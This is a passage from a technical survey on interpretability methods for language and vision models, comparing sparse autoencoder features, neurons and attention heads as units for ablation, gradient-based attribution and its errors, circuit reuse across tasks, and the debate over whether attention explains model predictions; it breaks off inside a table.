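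DAS's strong performance is unsurprising, since it is the only method that learns its directions from the variable being tested. Its lead over hidden dimensions still suggests that directions across many coordinates are generally better units than single coordinates. SAEs are based on the same idea, but the published dictionaries don't seem to contain the directions needed for these tasks.

Mueller and colleagues call hidden dimensions "neurons", so their result doesn't show that SAE features are worse than neurons in feed-forward blocks. Their test on attention heads shows that even a well-understood head can be too coarse a unit. When GPT-2 small has to name Mary rather than John, four S-inhibition heads carry two signals about the repeated name, its position and its identity. The researchers tried to predict how the model's preference would change when they swapped one signal. Assigning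 whole heads to each signal gave squared errors of 2.26 for position and 2.67 for identity. Picking coordinates within the heads reduced these to 2.05 and 2.23, and DAS reduced them to 1.93 and 2.19.

### What removing one feature does

A direct test is to remove a feature with an obvious meaning and see whether the matching behaviour suffers. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, did this for features tied to a single word. They removed each feature wherever it was active and measured the change in that word's logit. As a control, they removed a random feature of similar strength from the same SAE. Removing the single-word features lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls in 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one model-SAE pair.

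Most of these effects were small, however, so calling most of the features "necessary" is an overstatement. Removing a feature for an ordinary noun lowered the noun's logit by 0.06 on average, which reduces its odds by about 6%, and only 13% of such features changed the logit by more than 0.1. Features for numbers had a larger average effect, a drop of 0.52.

Part of the reason may be that a feature can respond to a word the model has just processed without helping to predict it as the next word. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compared feature directions with a model's input and output vocabulary. In Llama-3.1-8B, features in early layers mostly matched input words, and those in late layers mostly matched output words. This fits Cho and colleagues' finding that removing early features had little effect on the word's own logit but disturbed later layers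 more.

Liu and Deng also provide some of the best evidence in favour of learned features. They chose features whose direction promotes a coherent group of words, such as "cold", "chilled" and "freezer", and removed each one on the prompt that activated it most. They paired each with an equally strong control feature that had no such group. Removing the chosen feature changed the logit of its top word more than removing the control did in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. These conditions favour large effects, because the features were selected for promoting particular words and the prompts for activating them strongly. About a quarter of features in the two Gemma models tested met the selection criteria, and for those, a feature's weights are a good guide to what removing it will do.

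The choice of SAE may matter as well. Cho and colleagues removed individual features and checked whether each feature's word kept roughly its former rank among the words that the altered vector points to. With LlamaScope, a published family of SAEs, the word roughly kept its rank for 96–98% of features, which suggests that other features carried the same information. With two other families, the figure was 62–71% in most of the Gemma tests. The base model could be responsible for this difference, because in the tests across all layers they used LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model, and the other families only on Gemma models. Their abstract, however, presents it as a difference on the same base model. When they compared the two other families on the same Gemma models, using 627 features matched by word, the families differed only slightly in how far removal lowered the word's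 rank.

### A feature can be active without being used

Researchers often find features by looking for ones that are active when a behaviour occurs. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that this can be a poor way to predict the result of an ablation. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B continues with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that a statistical search ranked first hardly changed that probability. Removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. The researchers picked this example afterwards because it shows the contrast clearly.

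Suppose two numbers inside a model are always equal on ordinary text, but the model uses only the second to compute its output. Both predict the output perfectly, even though changing the first has no effect on it. Observing the model on more ordinary text therefore can't show which number the model uses.

Gradients can, because they measure how the output would respond to a change that never occurs naturally. For a feature with direction $u$ and activation $f_t$ at token $t$, the estimated effect of removing it is

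$$\Delta F\approx-\sum_t f_t\,u^{\top}\nabla_{h_t}F,$$

where $F$ is the model's output score. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for every feature at once. In four models, this estimate had the right sign for 91–97% of the ablations that had any effect. The predictions of a linear probe were right for only 17–35%. That is worse than guessing partly because the probe looked only at the last token. It predicted no effect for features that were active elsewhere, and Guo and colleagues counted those predictions as wrong.

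The researchers then chose sets of up to ten features for each task. Sets chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or by probe, for every model and task. The gradient estimate is local, though, and for most features it failed when the researchers pushed the activations to five times their normal maximum.

Defenders of SAEs can therefore argue that some disappointing results come from picking the wrong features. Antverg and Belinkov found that the hidden dimensions that encode information in BERT aren't necessarily the ones the model uses, so this problem isn't specific to SAEs. But poor feature selection doesn't explain why Mueller and colleagues got lower scores with SAE features than with hidden dimensions, because they chose the features by the effects of swapping them.

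### A different dictionary gives different features

Attention heads and neurons are fixed parts of the model, but the list of learned features changes with the size of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues asked whether larger dictionaries approach a correct list, which would have to be unique, complete and made of indivisible units.

They first added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If adding a feature improved the reconstruction, the smaller dictionary had been missing some of the information in that feature. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size, including one that was active on "make sure".

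Larger dictionaries tend to merge concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six features, one per colour and one per shape, with two active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for every combination, with only one active. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary's solution even though it contains no new information. To remove "blue" from the model, a researcher would have to ablate one feature in the small dictionary but three in the larger one.

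Real features show signs of such merging. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a first one, to describe each direction as a combination of about four simpler ones. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Subtracting the Einstein direction would therefore also remove some of "German" and "scientist". The breakdown is rough, since the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance. But given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the matching feature out of five 73% of the time.

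They conclude that SAEs can be useful without finding the one true set of units, and that researchers should try several dictionary sizes to see which suits the task. An ablation result that holds at several sizes would be more convincing than one from a single dictionary.

### The case for plain neurons

Neurons can be disabled without a learned dictionary, so there is no reconstruction error to account for. The usual objection is that a behaviour is spread over too many neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are.

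Their main test was whether Llama-3.1-8B matches verbs to subjects, continuing "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They ranked units by estimated importance, kept the top ones, and replaced all other units of the same kind with their averages. If $m$ is the difference in logit between the right and wrong verb forms, the circuit $C$ scores

$$\text{faithfulness}(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

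where $M$ is the intact model and $\varnothing$ is the model with all units of that kind averaged. They also did the reverse and averaged only the circuit. A good circuit scores near 1 when it is all that remains and near 0 when it is all that is missing.

Arora and colleagues closed the gap between neurons and SAE features with two changes. First, they used the neurons' own activations. Earlier studies had used the output of the feed-forward block, in which every coordinate mixes contributions from all the neurons. This change made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, they replaced the usual way of estimating importance, which averages gradients over several steps, with one that treats the model's nonlinear functions as fixed multipliers and needs a single backward pass. With both changes, about 200 neurons (counting a neuron separately at each token) reached nearly perfect scores,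 and SAE features did no better.

A circuit of 200 neurons is small enough to inspect, but it may still be hard to interpret. Each neuron may respond to several other things in other text, and removing it could affect all of them. The test sentences also follow four simple templates. More encouragingly, in a task that requires finding a city's state and then that state's capital, small groups of neurons represented separate steps, such as identifying the state, and steering them changed the answer.

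Arora and colleagues' other complaints about SAEs include the uninterpretable error and the expense of training new ones whenever the model changes. But Barez and colleagues point out that many learned features are much closer to having a single meaning than individual neurons are. Disabling a good learned feature gives a result that is easier to interpret, although a neuron is easier to disable exactly.

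### Breaking up attention heads

Learned features can also show how many jobs an attention head does. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE for every attention layer of GPT-2 small. Each one reconstructs the results of all 12 heads, laid end to end before the output matrix mixes them. A feature's direction $d_i$ therefore divides into 12 slices, one per head, and the share belonging to head $k$ is

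$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12}\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}.$$

Researchers read through the ten features with the largest share for each of the 144 heads. In only 14 heads were all ten closely related, which suggests that about 90% of heads have at least two different jobs. This is a rough estimate based on human judgement, and it could be too high if some heads follow a pattern that ten features don't reveal.

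They used ordinary ablation to check head 10.2, whose features suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and helps complete the random-looking ends of web addresses. Removing it did more damage on both tasks than removing any other head in its layer. Someone who had tested only one of these tasks could easily have named the head after that task.

A single job can also be spread over several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer in which each feature could move information through any mixture of the original heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the replacement needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features became harder to interpret. They treat this as moderate evidence that jobs are spread over heads, because a restricted model will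 always fit somewhat worse. They also found that a single SAE trained on two layers together did better than two separate ones, so some features probably span layers too.

He and colleagues tried to extract the underlying units with low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. It replaces the 12 heads in a layer of the small model Pythia-160M with about 6,000 much simpler ones, of which only 64 are active for any token. Each simple head writes along a single direction $w^h$, with a strength of

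$$z_i^h=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}^h\,v_j^h,$$

where $A_{ij}^h$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$ and $v_j^h$ is one number read from token $j$. The separate terms of the sum show which earlier tokens caused the activation, much like an attention map that already includes the values.

About a quarter of the simple heads captured behaviour spread across several original heads. One of them continues repeated phrases only when the next word is "you", and it draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7. Ablating either original head would remove only part of this behaviour, along with everything else that head does.

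In Llama-3.1-8B, the method found simple heads that each fetch a partial description of a number. For "36+62=", one head responds if the first number is between 27 and 43, another if it ends in 4, 5 or 6, and a third if it ends in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Many units evidently contribute to what looks like a single copying step.

However, Lorsa doesn't fully separate the units. Groups of 64 simple heads in Pythia, and 128 in Llama, share queries and keys, because accuracy fell when the researchers gave each head its own, much smaller queries and keys. Most of the simple heads are never active, and the replacement doesn't reproduce the original layer exactly. To compare interpretability, the researchers had a language model describe each unit and scored each description by how well it predicted the unit's activity. Lorsa's heads scored about as well as SAE features.

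### Finding what nobody was looking for

The strongest reply to the benchmark results is that the benchmarks test only variables researchers have already thought of. DAS can find where a model stores the position of a name, but only after someone has guessed that the model stores it. Training an SAE requires no such guess, and Kissane and colleagues used SAEs to settle a question that Wang and colleagues had left open in their study of GPT-2 small.

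In the prompts about Mary and John, the induction heads signal where the repeated name first appeared, but Wang and colleagues didn't know how the model encodes this position. Kissane and colleagues removed the SAE features of layer 5 one at a time, keeping the reconstruction error, and found three whose removal clearly reduced the model's preference for the right name. All three were active on repeated names that had earlier appeared next to the word "and". This suggested that the model records only whether the name came before or after "and".

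They then tested the idea without the SAE. At the repeated name, they replaced the outputs of the attention layers containing the induction heads with outputs from other prompts. When those prompts had different names and extra text but the name was on the same side of "and", the model kept 93% of its preference for the right name, relative to zeroing those outputs. It kept 43% when the prompts differed from the originals only in using "alongside" instead of "and".

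The same approach explained why GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5 that seem to do the same thing. The features of head 5.1 were active mainly where at least two tokens in a row had been repeated, while those of head 5.5 were active after just one repeated token. Kissane and colleagues took real examples of longer repetitions and changed one token so that only one repeated token remained. Head 5.1's average attention to the token that should come next fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. In both cases, researchers got the idea from the learned features and confirmed it with experiments on the original heads and layers.

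## Is disabling heads more tractable than disabling features?

Attention heads are easier to search than hidden features because there are few enough to test every one and even every pair. The heads and other large parts that matter for a task also tend to stay the same from one example to the next. Disabling neurons or learned features is more precise, because removing the ones that matter for one task does less harm to other tasks. The main study behind the last two points counted whole feed-forward blocks alongside heads, so it is only partly evidence about heads.

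### The cost of testing everything

Testing each head of BERT-base separately takes 144 runs over a test set, and testing each neuron takes 36,864. Pairs also need testing, because two heads that can replace each other appear useless when disabled one at a time. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs among $n$ units, or 10,296 for heads and about 679 million for neurons.

BERT-base processed about 125 examples per second on the graphics cards that Michel and colleagues used, so one run over the roughly 9,800 validation examples of MultiNLI would take about 79 seconds. The table shows how long each search would take at that speed.

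| What to remove | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Each head | 144 | 3 hours |
| Each hidden dimension, in all layers at once | 768 | 17 hours |
| Each pair of heads | 10,296 | 9 days |
| Each neuron | 36,864 | 34 days |
| Each pair of neurons | 679,458,816 | 1,700 years |

Newer hardware is much faster and runs many tests in parallel, but testing every neuron still takes 256 times as long as testing every head. Hidden dimensions are nearly as quick to test as heads, but removing a single one rarely has a visible effect, except for a few outliers. Testing every larger group is infeasible even for heads, since 144 heads have about $2\times10^{43}$ subsets.

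The gap is wider in newer models. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with eight heads and one feed-forward block each, or 234 components in all. It has 239,616 neurons, and the sparse autoencoders that Li and Subramani used for it have 425,984 learned features in total. Most features are inactive on any one prompt, and zeroing an inactive feature changes nothing. When they compared each prompt with a slightly altered version, only about 10,700 to 31,100 features differed. That is still far more than 234, and someone has to train the autoencoders first. Mainly for these reasons, Li and Subramani tested features in only one of their five models.

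### Scoring every unit at once

Gradients avoid most of this cost by estimating the effect of every ablation together. Michel and colleagues let a head's mask variable $\xi_h$ take any value between 0 (removed) and 1 (intact). Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the model's loss on one example. If the loss changed along a straight line as $\xi_h$ went from 1 to 0, removing the head would change it by exactly $-\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\xi_h$. The head adds $\xi_h\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ to its layer's sum, so by the chain rule, at $\xi_h=1$,

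$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\xi_h}=\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x)}.$$

The first factor is the vector that the head adds, and the second is the loss's sensitivity to small changes in that vector. A single backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives the second factor for all heads. The importance score is the average size of the product:

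$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|.$$

The absolute value makes the score measure how much a head affects the loss, whether it helps or hurts. Without the absolute value, a head that lowers the loss by 0.2 on half the examples and raises it by 0.2 on the other half would score 0.

When Michel and colleagues removed many heads, choosing them by this score preserved performance better than choosing them by the exact single-head ablation results. One likely reason is that accuracy changes only when an answer changes between right and wrong. Most of the exact results were therefore close to zero and hard to tell from noise, while the loss also reflects smaller changes.

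Attribution patching extends the idea to counterfactual ablation with a matched prompt $x^*$. If $F$ is the output score of interest and $a$ is the activation of any unit, the estimate is

$$\Delta F\approx\big(a(x^*)-a(x)\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a(x)}.$$

With $a(x^*)$ replaced by zero and the loss as $F$, this is the same as Michel and colleagues' score, apart from the sign and the absolute value. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out that two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every unit in the model. An exact test would need a separate run for each neuron activation. In the paper's example, Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion of these on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron separately at each token.

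### Where the estimates go wrong

A gradient describes how the output responds to small changes, but an ablation is usually a large change. Suppose a head gives one token 99% of its attention, and replacing that token's key lowers its score by 9.2, which leaves it with 1%. The attention weight falls by 0.98, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.09 because the softmax is almost flat near 99%.

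Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over $m$ points on the way from one prompt to the other:

$$\Delta F\approx\big(a(x^*)-a(x)\big)^{\top}\,\frac1m\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\right|_{\,z^*+\frac{k}{m}(z-z^*)}.$$

Here $z$ and $z^*$ are the token vectors that enter the model for the two prompts. Li and Subramani use five points. In the attention example, five evenly spaced scores would give a predicted fall of 0.97, very close to the true value. In a real model, though, the points in between are blends of the two prompts' vectors, unlike any input in training.

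Kramár and colleagues describe a second kind of failure, in which a unit's direct effect nearly cancels its effect through later layers. If the two effects are 1.00 and −0.90, the true total is 0.10, but overestimating the size of the second by 10% shrinks the estimate to 0.01. Self-repair produces this kind of near-cancellation. They address it by repeating the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, so that the two effects don't cancel in every repetition. For the first kind of failure, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after. They then test the highest-ranked units one by one, and patch random groups of the others to check whether the ranking missed any units with large effects.

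Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching's estimates with exact measurements for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, and was highest for recalling facts. In GPT-2, a head that helps detect repeated names had the seventh-largest true effect on the Mary-and-John task but ranked 27th in the estimates, so a shortlist of 20 would have missed it.

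Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by adding a term for the curvature of the network's response, which moved this head up to 12th place. But the correction takes at least two backward passes per head and prompt, while measuring the head's effect exactly by patching it takes one forward pass. Patching is therefore the better way to check a particular head.

Exact measurements can also improve the estimates for units that nobody measured. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) relies on many estimates for the same prompt being wrong in the same direction. The researchers measure a small sample of units exactly and add the median error to the estimates for all unmeasured units. They use their remaining exact measurements on the units with the largest estimates. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer, this left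 17–26% less error than using all 256 on the units with the largest estimates.

Each unit's error also tends to repeat across prompts. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in attention heads' estimated average effects on factual recall by 75–79%. In a small example with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. A few badly misjudged heads can therefore distort an otherwise accurate ranking.

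Disabling learned features has its own difficulty, because removing one can change which others are active. In sparse autoencoders that keep only the top $k$ features, a tiny change in score can switch a feature on or off. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, removed single features from small models and found that a different set of features was active one layer later in 74–89% of cases. The usual gradient estimate assumes that the set stays the same. For one pair of layers, its median error was 0.739, on a scale where predicting no change gives an error of 1.

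Applying the estimated changes to all the scores and choosing the top $k$ again lowered the error to 0.121, but for the numbers of ablations Li timed, it was still slower than rerunning the model. It also predicted the model's choice of verb form less accurately, even though it predicted the features better. The problem therefore mainly affects people who trace how one feature influences another, and less those who only want a feature's effect on the output.

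With gradients, screening neurons thus takes about as much compute as screening heads, but the estimates for neurons are harder to check. A researcher can check the estimates for Gemma-2-2B's 208 heads by testing every head exactly. The model has 239,616 neurons, so exact tests are usually feasible only for a shortlist, which may leave out important neurons.

### Do the same units matter for every example?

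A list of important units is more useful if it holds for a whole task and differs from the lists for other tasks. Li and Subramani measured both properties in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, the Mary-and-John task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. They repeated the measurements for two sets of units, first heads and whole feed-forward blocks, then neurons.

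For each of 1,000 examples, they scored all units and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit $C_i$. The task's circuit $S$ consists of every unit that appears in at least half of these. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{reuse}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

If the examples' circuits were random, almost no unit would appear in half of them, and reuse would be close to zero for large and small units alike.

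To test whether a circuit is specific to its task, they zeroed it and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the loss of accuracy on task $A$ after removing the circuit for task $B$. The specificity gap compares a task's own circuit with the circuits of the other five:

$$\text{gap}_A=\Delta_A^A-\frac15\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B.$$

The table gives results for two ways of scoring units, integrated gradients and relevance patching. Relevance patching is the single-pass method Arora and colleagues used to find their small neuron circuits. Necessity follows Li and Subramani's definition, which subtracts the damage caused by a random ablation.

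| | Heads and blocks, integrated gradients | Heads and blocks, relevance patching | Neurons, integrated gradients | Neurons, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Gap, zero ablation | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Gap, mean ablation | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |

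With integrated gradients, a task's circuit of heads and blocks accounts for nearly all of a typical example's circuit, but removing it hurts the task barely more than removing another task's circuit. By contrast, the few neurons that recur across examples are important and fairly specific to the task, but they make up only a small part of what the model uses on any one example. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zeros doesn't change this pattern.

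The scoring method has a surprisingly large effect on which circuit is found. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of units they share by the number that appear in either. For heads and blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the circuits that integrated gradients gave for two different tasks. High reuse across examples therefore doesn't mean that another method would find the same circuit.

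In Gemma-2-2B, learned features behaved much like neurons. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, while reuse of heads and blocks was over 90% on every task. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the intact model's accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Features had the clear advantage of smaller circuits, which averaged 226 features against 2,242 neurons. A dictionary four times as large did not make the features more consistent on the three tasks where Li and Subramani tried it.

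Low reuse isn't always a flaw. On the Mary-and-John task, removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features made the right name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the ones that select the name vary with the example. A model might well use different features for "Mary" and "Susan", in which case no method could fit everything that matters into a single list for the whole task.

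### How much of this is about heads?

In the Gemma models, high reuse and a small gap show very little, because both are almost unavoidable. With integrated gradients, an example's circuit in Gemma-2-2B contains 24 components, and on average 20 to 24 of them are feed-forward blocks, depending on the task. The model has only 26 such blocks, so any two sets of 24 blocks share at least 22. Removing nearly every feed-forward block should damage any task, whichever task the components were selected for.

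The Llama and Qwen models are more informative, because heads make up between half and three quarters of their circuits. The gap in these models is also close to zero, from −0.6 to 2.7 points. But an example's circuit also contains most of the model's feed-forward blocks (17 to 28 of 28 in the Llama models), and removing those could hide any difference the heads make.

Relevance patching selects fewer blocks in Gemma, so heads make up 38–81% of the circuits, and the gap rises modestly to about 13 points in both Gemma models. This suggests that the blocks accounted for some of the missing specificity. In the Llama and Qwen models, relevance patching also selects many heads, but the gap stays within about one point of zero. Disabling those circuits did little more damage than disabling random ones, with a necessity of 0.07 to 0.21, so the small gap is weak evidence about specificity. Circuits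 made only of heads would be needed to settle the question.

Two smaller results fit the idea that shared components serve general functions. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were feed-forward blocks and three were heads, one of which mostly attends to the token that marks the beginning of the text. Li and Subramani also removed only the components that were in one task's circuit and missing from another's. For most tasks, this harmed the other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy when its components were removed, while the other tasks lost 25% on average. Large components can therefore be fairly specific to a task, at least one as unusual as arithmetic.

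Evidence about heads alone comes from a vision transformer called ViT-B, which has 12 heads per layer. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, used integrated gradients to estimate how much each coordinate of the heads' results contributes to the model's chosen label for an image. They added up the contributions within each head and measured how unevenly the 12 totals were distributed. Their measure, the Hoyer index, is

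$$H(v)=\frac{\sqrt{n}-\lVert v\rVert_1/\lVert v\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n}-1},\qquad n=12,$$

where $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the totals' absolute values and $\lVert v\rVert_2$ is the length of the vector they form. It is 1 if a single head contributes everything and 0 if all contribute equally.

If heads were natural units, contributions should be more concentrated in real heads than in random groups of coordinates. They were more concentrated, but the difference was small compared with the variation between images. The contributions of single coordinates were much more uneven, sometimes with an index above 0.5. Melander and colleagues conclude that heads in this model specialise very little.

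The comparison with random groups is stronger evidence than the comparison with single coordinates. Adding up many coordinates evens out differences in any grouping, so heads would score lower than single coordinates even if they were somewhat specialised. The index measures how concentrated contributions are for a single image, so a head that does one well-defined job on every image, such as passing on information from neighbouring patches, would not make the distribution uneven. Melander and colleagues did not remove single heads, and removing a whole attention layer lowered performance by only about 10%.

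### Gender bias in heads and hidden dimensions

Researchers rarely study the same behaviour through both attention heads and individual hidden features in one project. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) did so for gender bias in GPT-2 in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They call individual hidden dimensions "neurons".

In one of their examples, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that" the ratio is 13.1. To find out which units carry this difference, Vig and colleagues kept "nurse" in the text but gave selected coordinates of its vector the values they would have for "man". The indirect effect of the coordinates $z$ is the average relative change in the ratio $y$:

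$$\text{indirect effect}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y(\text{nurse},\,z\text{ from man})}{y(\text{nurse})}-1\right].$$

A tiny fraction of the coordinates had as much effect as all of them together. Most of these were in the input vectors or the first layer. Giving every input coordinate of "nurse" the value for "man" is the same as changing the word, so this result is less surprising than it sounds.

To test heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The model's continuation shows which person it takes "she" to refer to. They replaced a head's attention from "she" with its attention from "he" in the otherwise identical sentence. Changing ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had the same effect as changing all of them. The first six heads their search selected were in layers 4 and 5.

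Across models and datasets, the sum of the effects of changing single heads also differed by only 0.7–11.3% from the effect of changing all heads together. Testing one head at a time is reliable when effects add up like this, but the effects of GPT-2's name movers did not come close to adding up. Vig and colleagues changed only where heads attend from a single word, which may leave less room for other heads to compensate.

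In the same project, Vig and colleagues could search for the best set of heads by adding one head at a time, but they selected coordinates in batches of 96 to save computation.

The two experiments used different sentences and different measures of bias, so finding the heads in the middle layers and the coordinates in the first layer does not show that gender bias is located in either place. The coordinates show where the model represents the stereotype attached to a word like "nurse", and the heads show how it connects a pronoun to one of two people.

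### Choosing a unit for a question

Heads are the better choice for questions about how information moves between tokens, such as which earlier word a pronoun draws on or how a model continues a repeated phrase. Only heads move information between tokens, so some of them must be involved. Disabling heads works best when the model has a few hundred of them and a handful produce the behaviour. A researcher can then test every head exactly, test all pairs among the stronger candidates, and compare the results with those from disabling random heads in the same layers.

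Neurons and learned features are better suited to studying what information the model uses, or to changing one behaviour while leaving others alone. Neurons work best for a narrow task with an obvious matched prompt, such as "The parent" for "The parents". Gradients can then narrow the candidates to few enough neurons to test exactly. Learned features are most useful when nobody knows which concepts to look for, provided a good autoencoder for the model already exists.

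Heads and features can also be tested in sequence. Testing all the heads narrows the search to a few, and splitting those into coordinates or learned features then shows which of their several functions matters for the task. The first step will miss anything that feed-forward blocks do on their own. For arithmetic or factual recall, which may depend heavily on those blocks, it makes more sense to include neurons from the start.

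## Can attention pictures and ablation find a fault in a model?

An attention picture can suggest where a fault lies, but it is weak evidence by itself, because a model can sometimes give the same answer with a very different attention map. Ablation can test the suggestion. Researchers have blocked planted faults by editing attention maps, and have made a classifier rely less on gender by removing learned features. In both cases they already knew what kind of fault to look for.

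### Is attention an explanation?

Suppose a model rates a film review as negative and gives most of its attention to the word "waste". In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention like this shows which words caused a model's answer. They worked mostly with BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions. These models use attention only once, to average the word vectors into a single vector just before the answer.

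If attention explains an answer, words with more attention should also matter more by other measures. Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For film reviews, τ averaged 0.37, so the rankings agreed on about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. For posts about hockey or baseball, τ was about 0.1. Rankings based on deleting one word at a time generally matched attention no better.

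They then changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. In one negative review, shuffling the weights at random changed the model's output, a number between 0 and 1, by a median of only 0.006. For classification tasks, they also searched for the attention map $\tilde\alpha$ that differs most from the original map $\alpha$ without changing the prediction $\hat y$ by more than 0.01:

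$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\;\mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\tfrac12\sum_c\big|\hat y_c(\tilde\alpha)-\hat y_c(\alpha)\big|\le 0.01.$$

Here $c$ runs over the possible answers, and JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical maps and at most 0.69. In the same review, the search moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. Many texts had such alternative attention maps. The main exception was medical records that the model classified as diabetic. In those records, a few telltale words probably decide the answer, and moving attention away from them changed it.

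A likely reason for the other results is that a BiLSTM's vector for "was" already contains information from the rest of the review, including "waste". With a simple network that processes each word separately, τ for film reviews rose to about 0.65.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed items from the attention layer of trained text classifiers by setting their attention weights to zero and rescaling the rest to add up to 1. In models that attend to whole sentences, the decision stayed the same in roughly 84–90% of cases both when they removed the sentence with the most attention and when they instead removed a random one. Part of the reason is that several sentences may each reveal the topic.

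They also removed items one after another until the decision changed. Following the attention ranking often took fewer removals than a random order, so attention contains some information about importance. But in every model that mixes context into its word vectors, a gradient ranking took fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it took more. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients, or better.

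### Plausible and faithful explanations

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that Jain and Wallace set the attention weights by hand for each text, bypassing the part of the model that computes them. A trained model might never produce those weights. They also argue that an explanation can be valid without being the only possible one.

"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the models needed attention by training them with uniform attention weights. On two news tasks, the F1 score fell by less than 0.01, so attention maps from those tasks can't settle whether attention explains a model's predictions. The paper also compared eight copies of the model trained from different random starting points. The copies produced similar maps on one set of film reviews, but the maps varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes it less surprising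 that a search could find a different map for the same prediction.

Next, they trained a second model to imitate the first one's predictions while attending differently. If $a$ is the new model and $b$ the original, the new model minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac12\sum_c\big|\hat y_{a,c}-\hat y_{b,c}\big|-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\Vert\,\alpha_b),$$

where KL is another measure of how much two maps differ and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards that difference. On all four remaining datasets, some of these models had an average JSD above 0.4 from the original maps and about the same F1 score. The maps were less extreme than those from Jain and Wallace's search, but a trained model can clearly reach the same answers with different attention.

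Finally, they gave the attention weights to a simple classifier that processes each word without its context. The table shows the classifier's F1 score with weights from different sources.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
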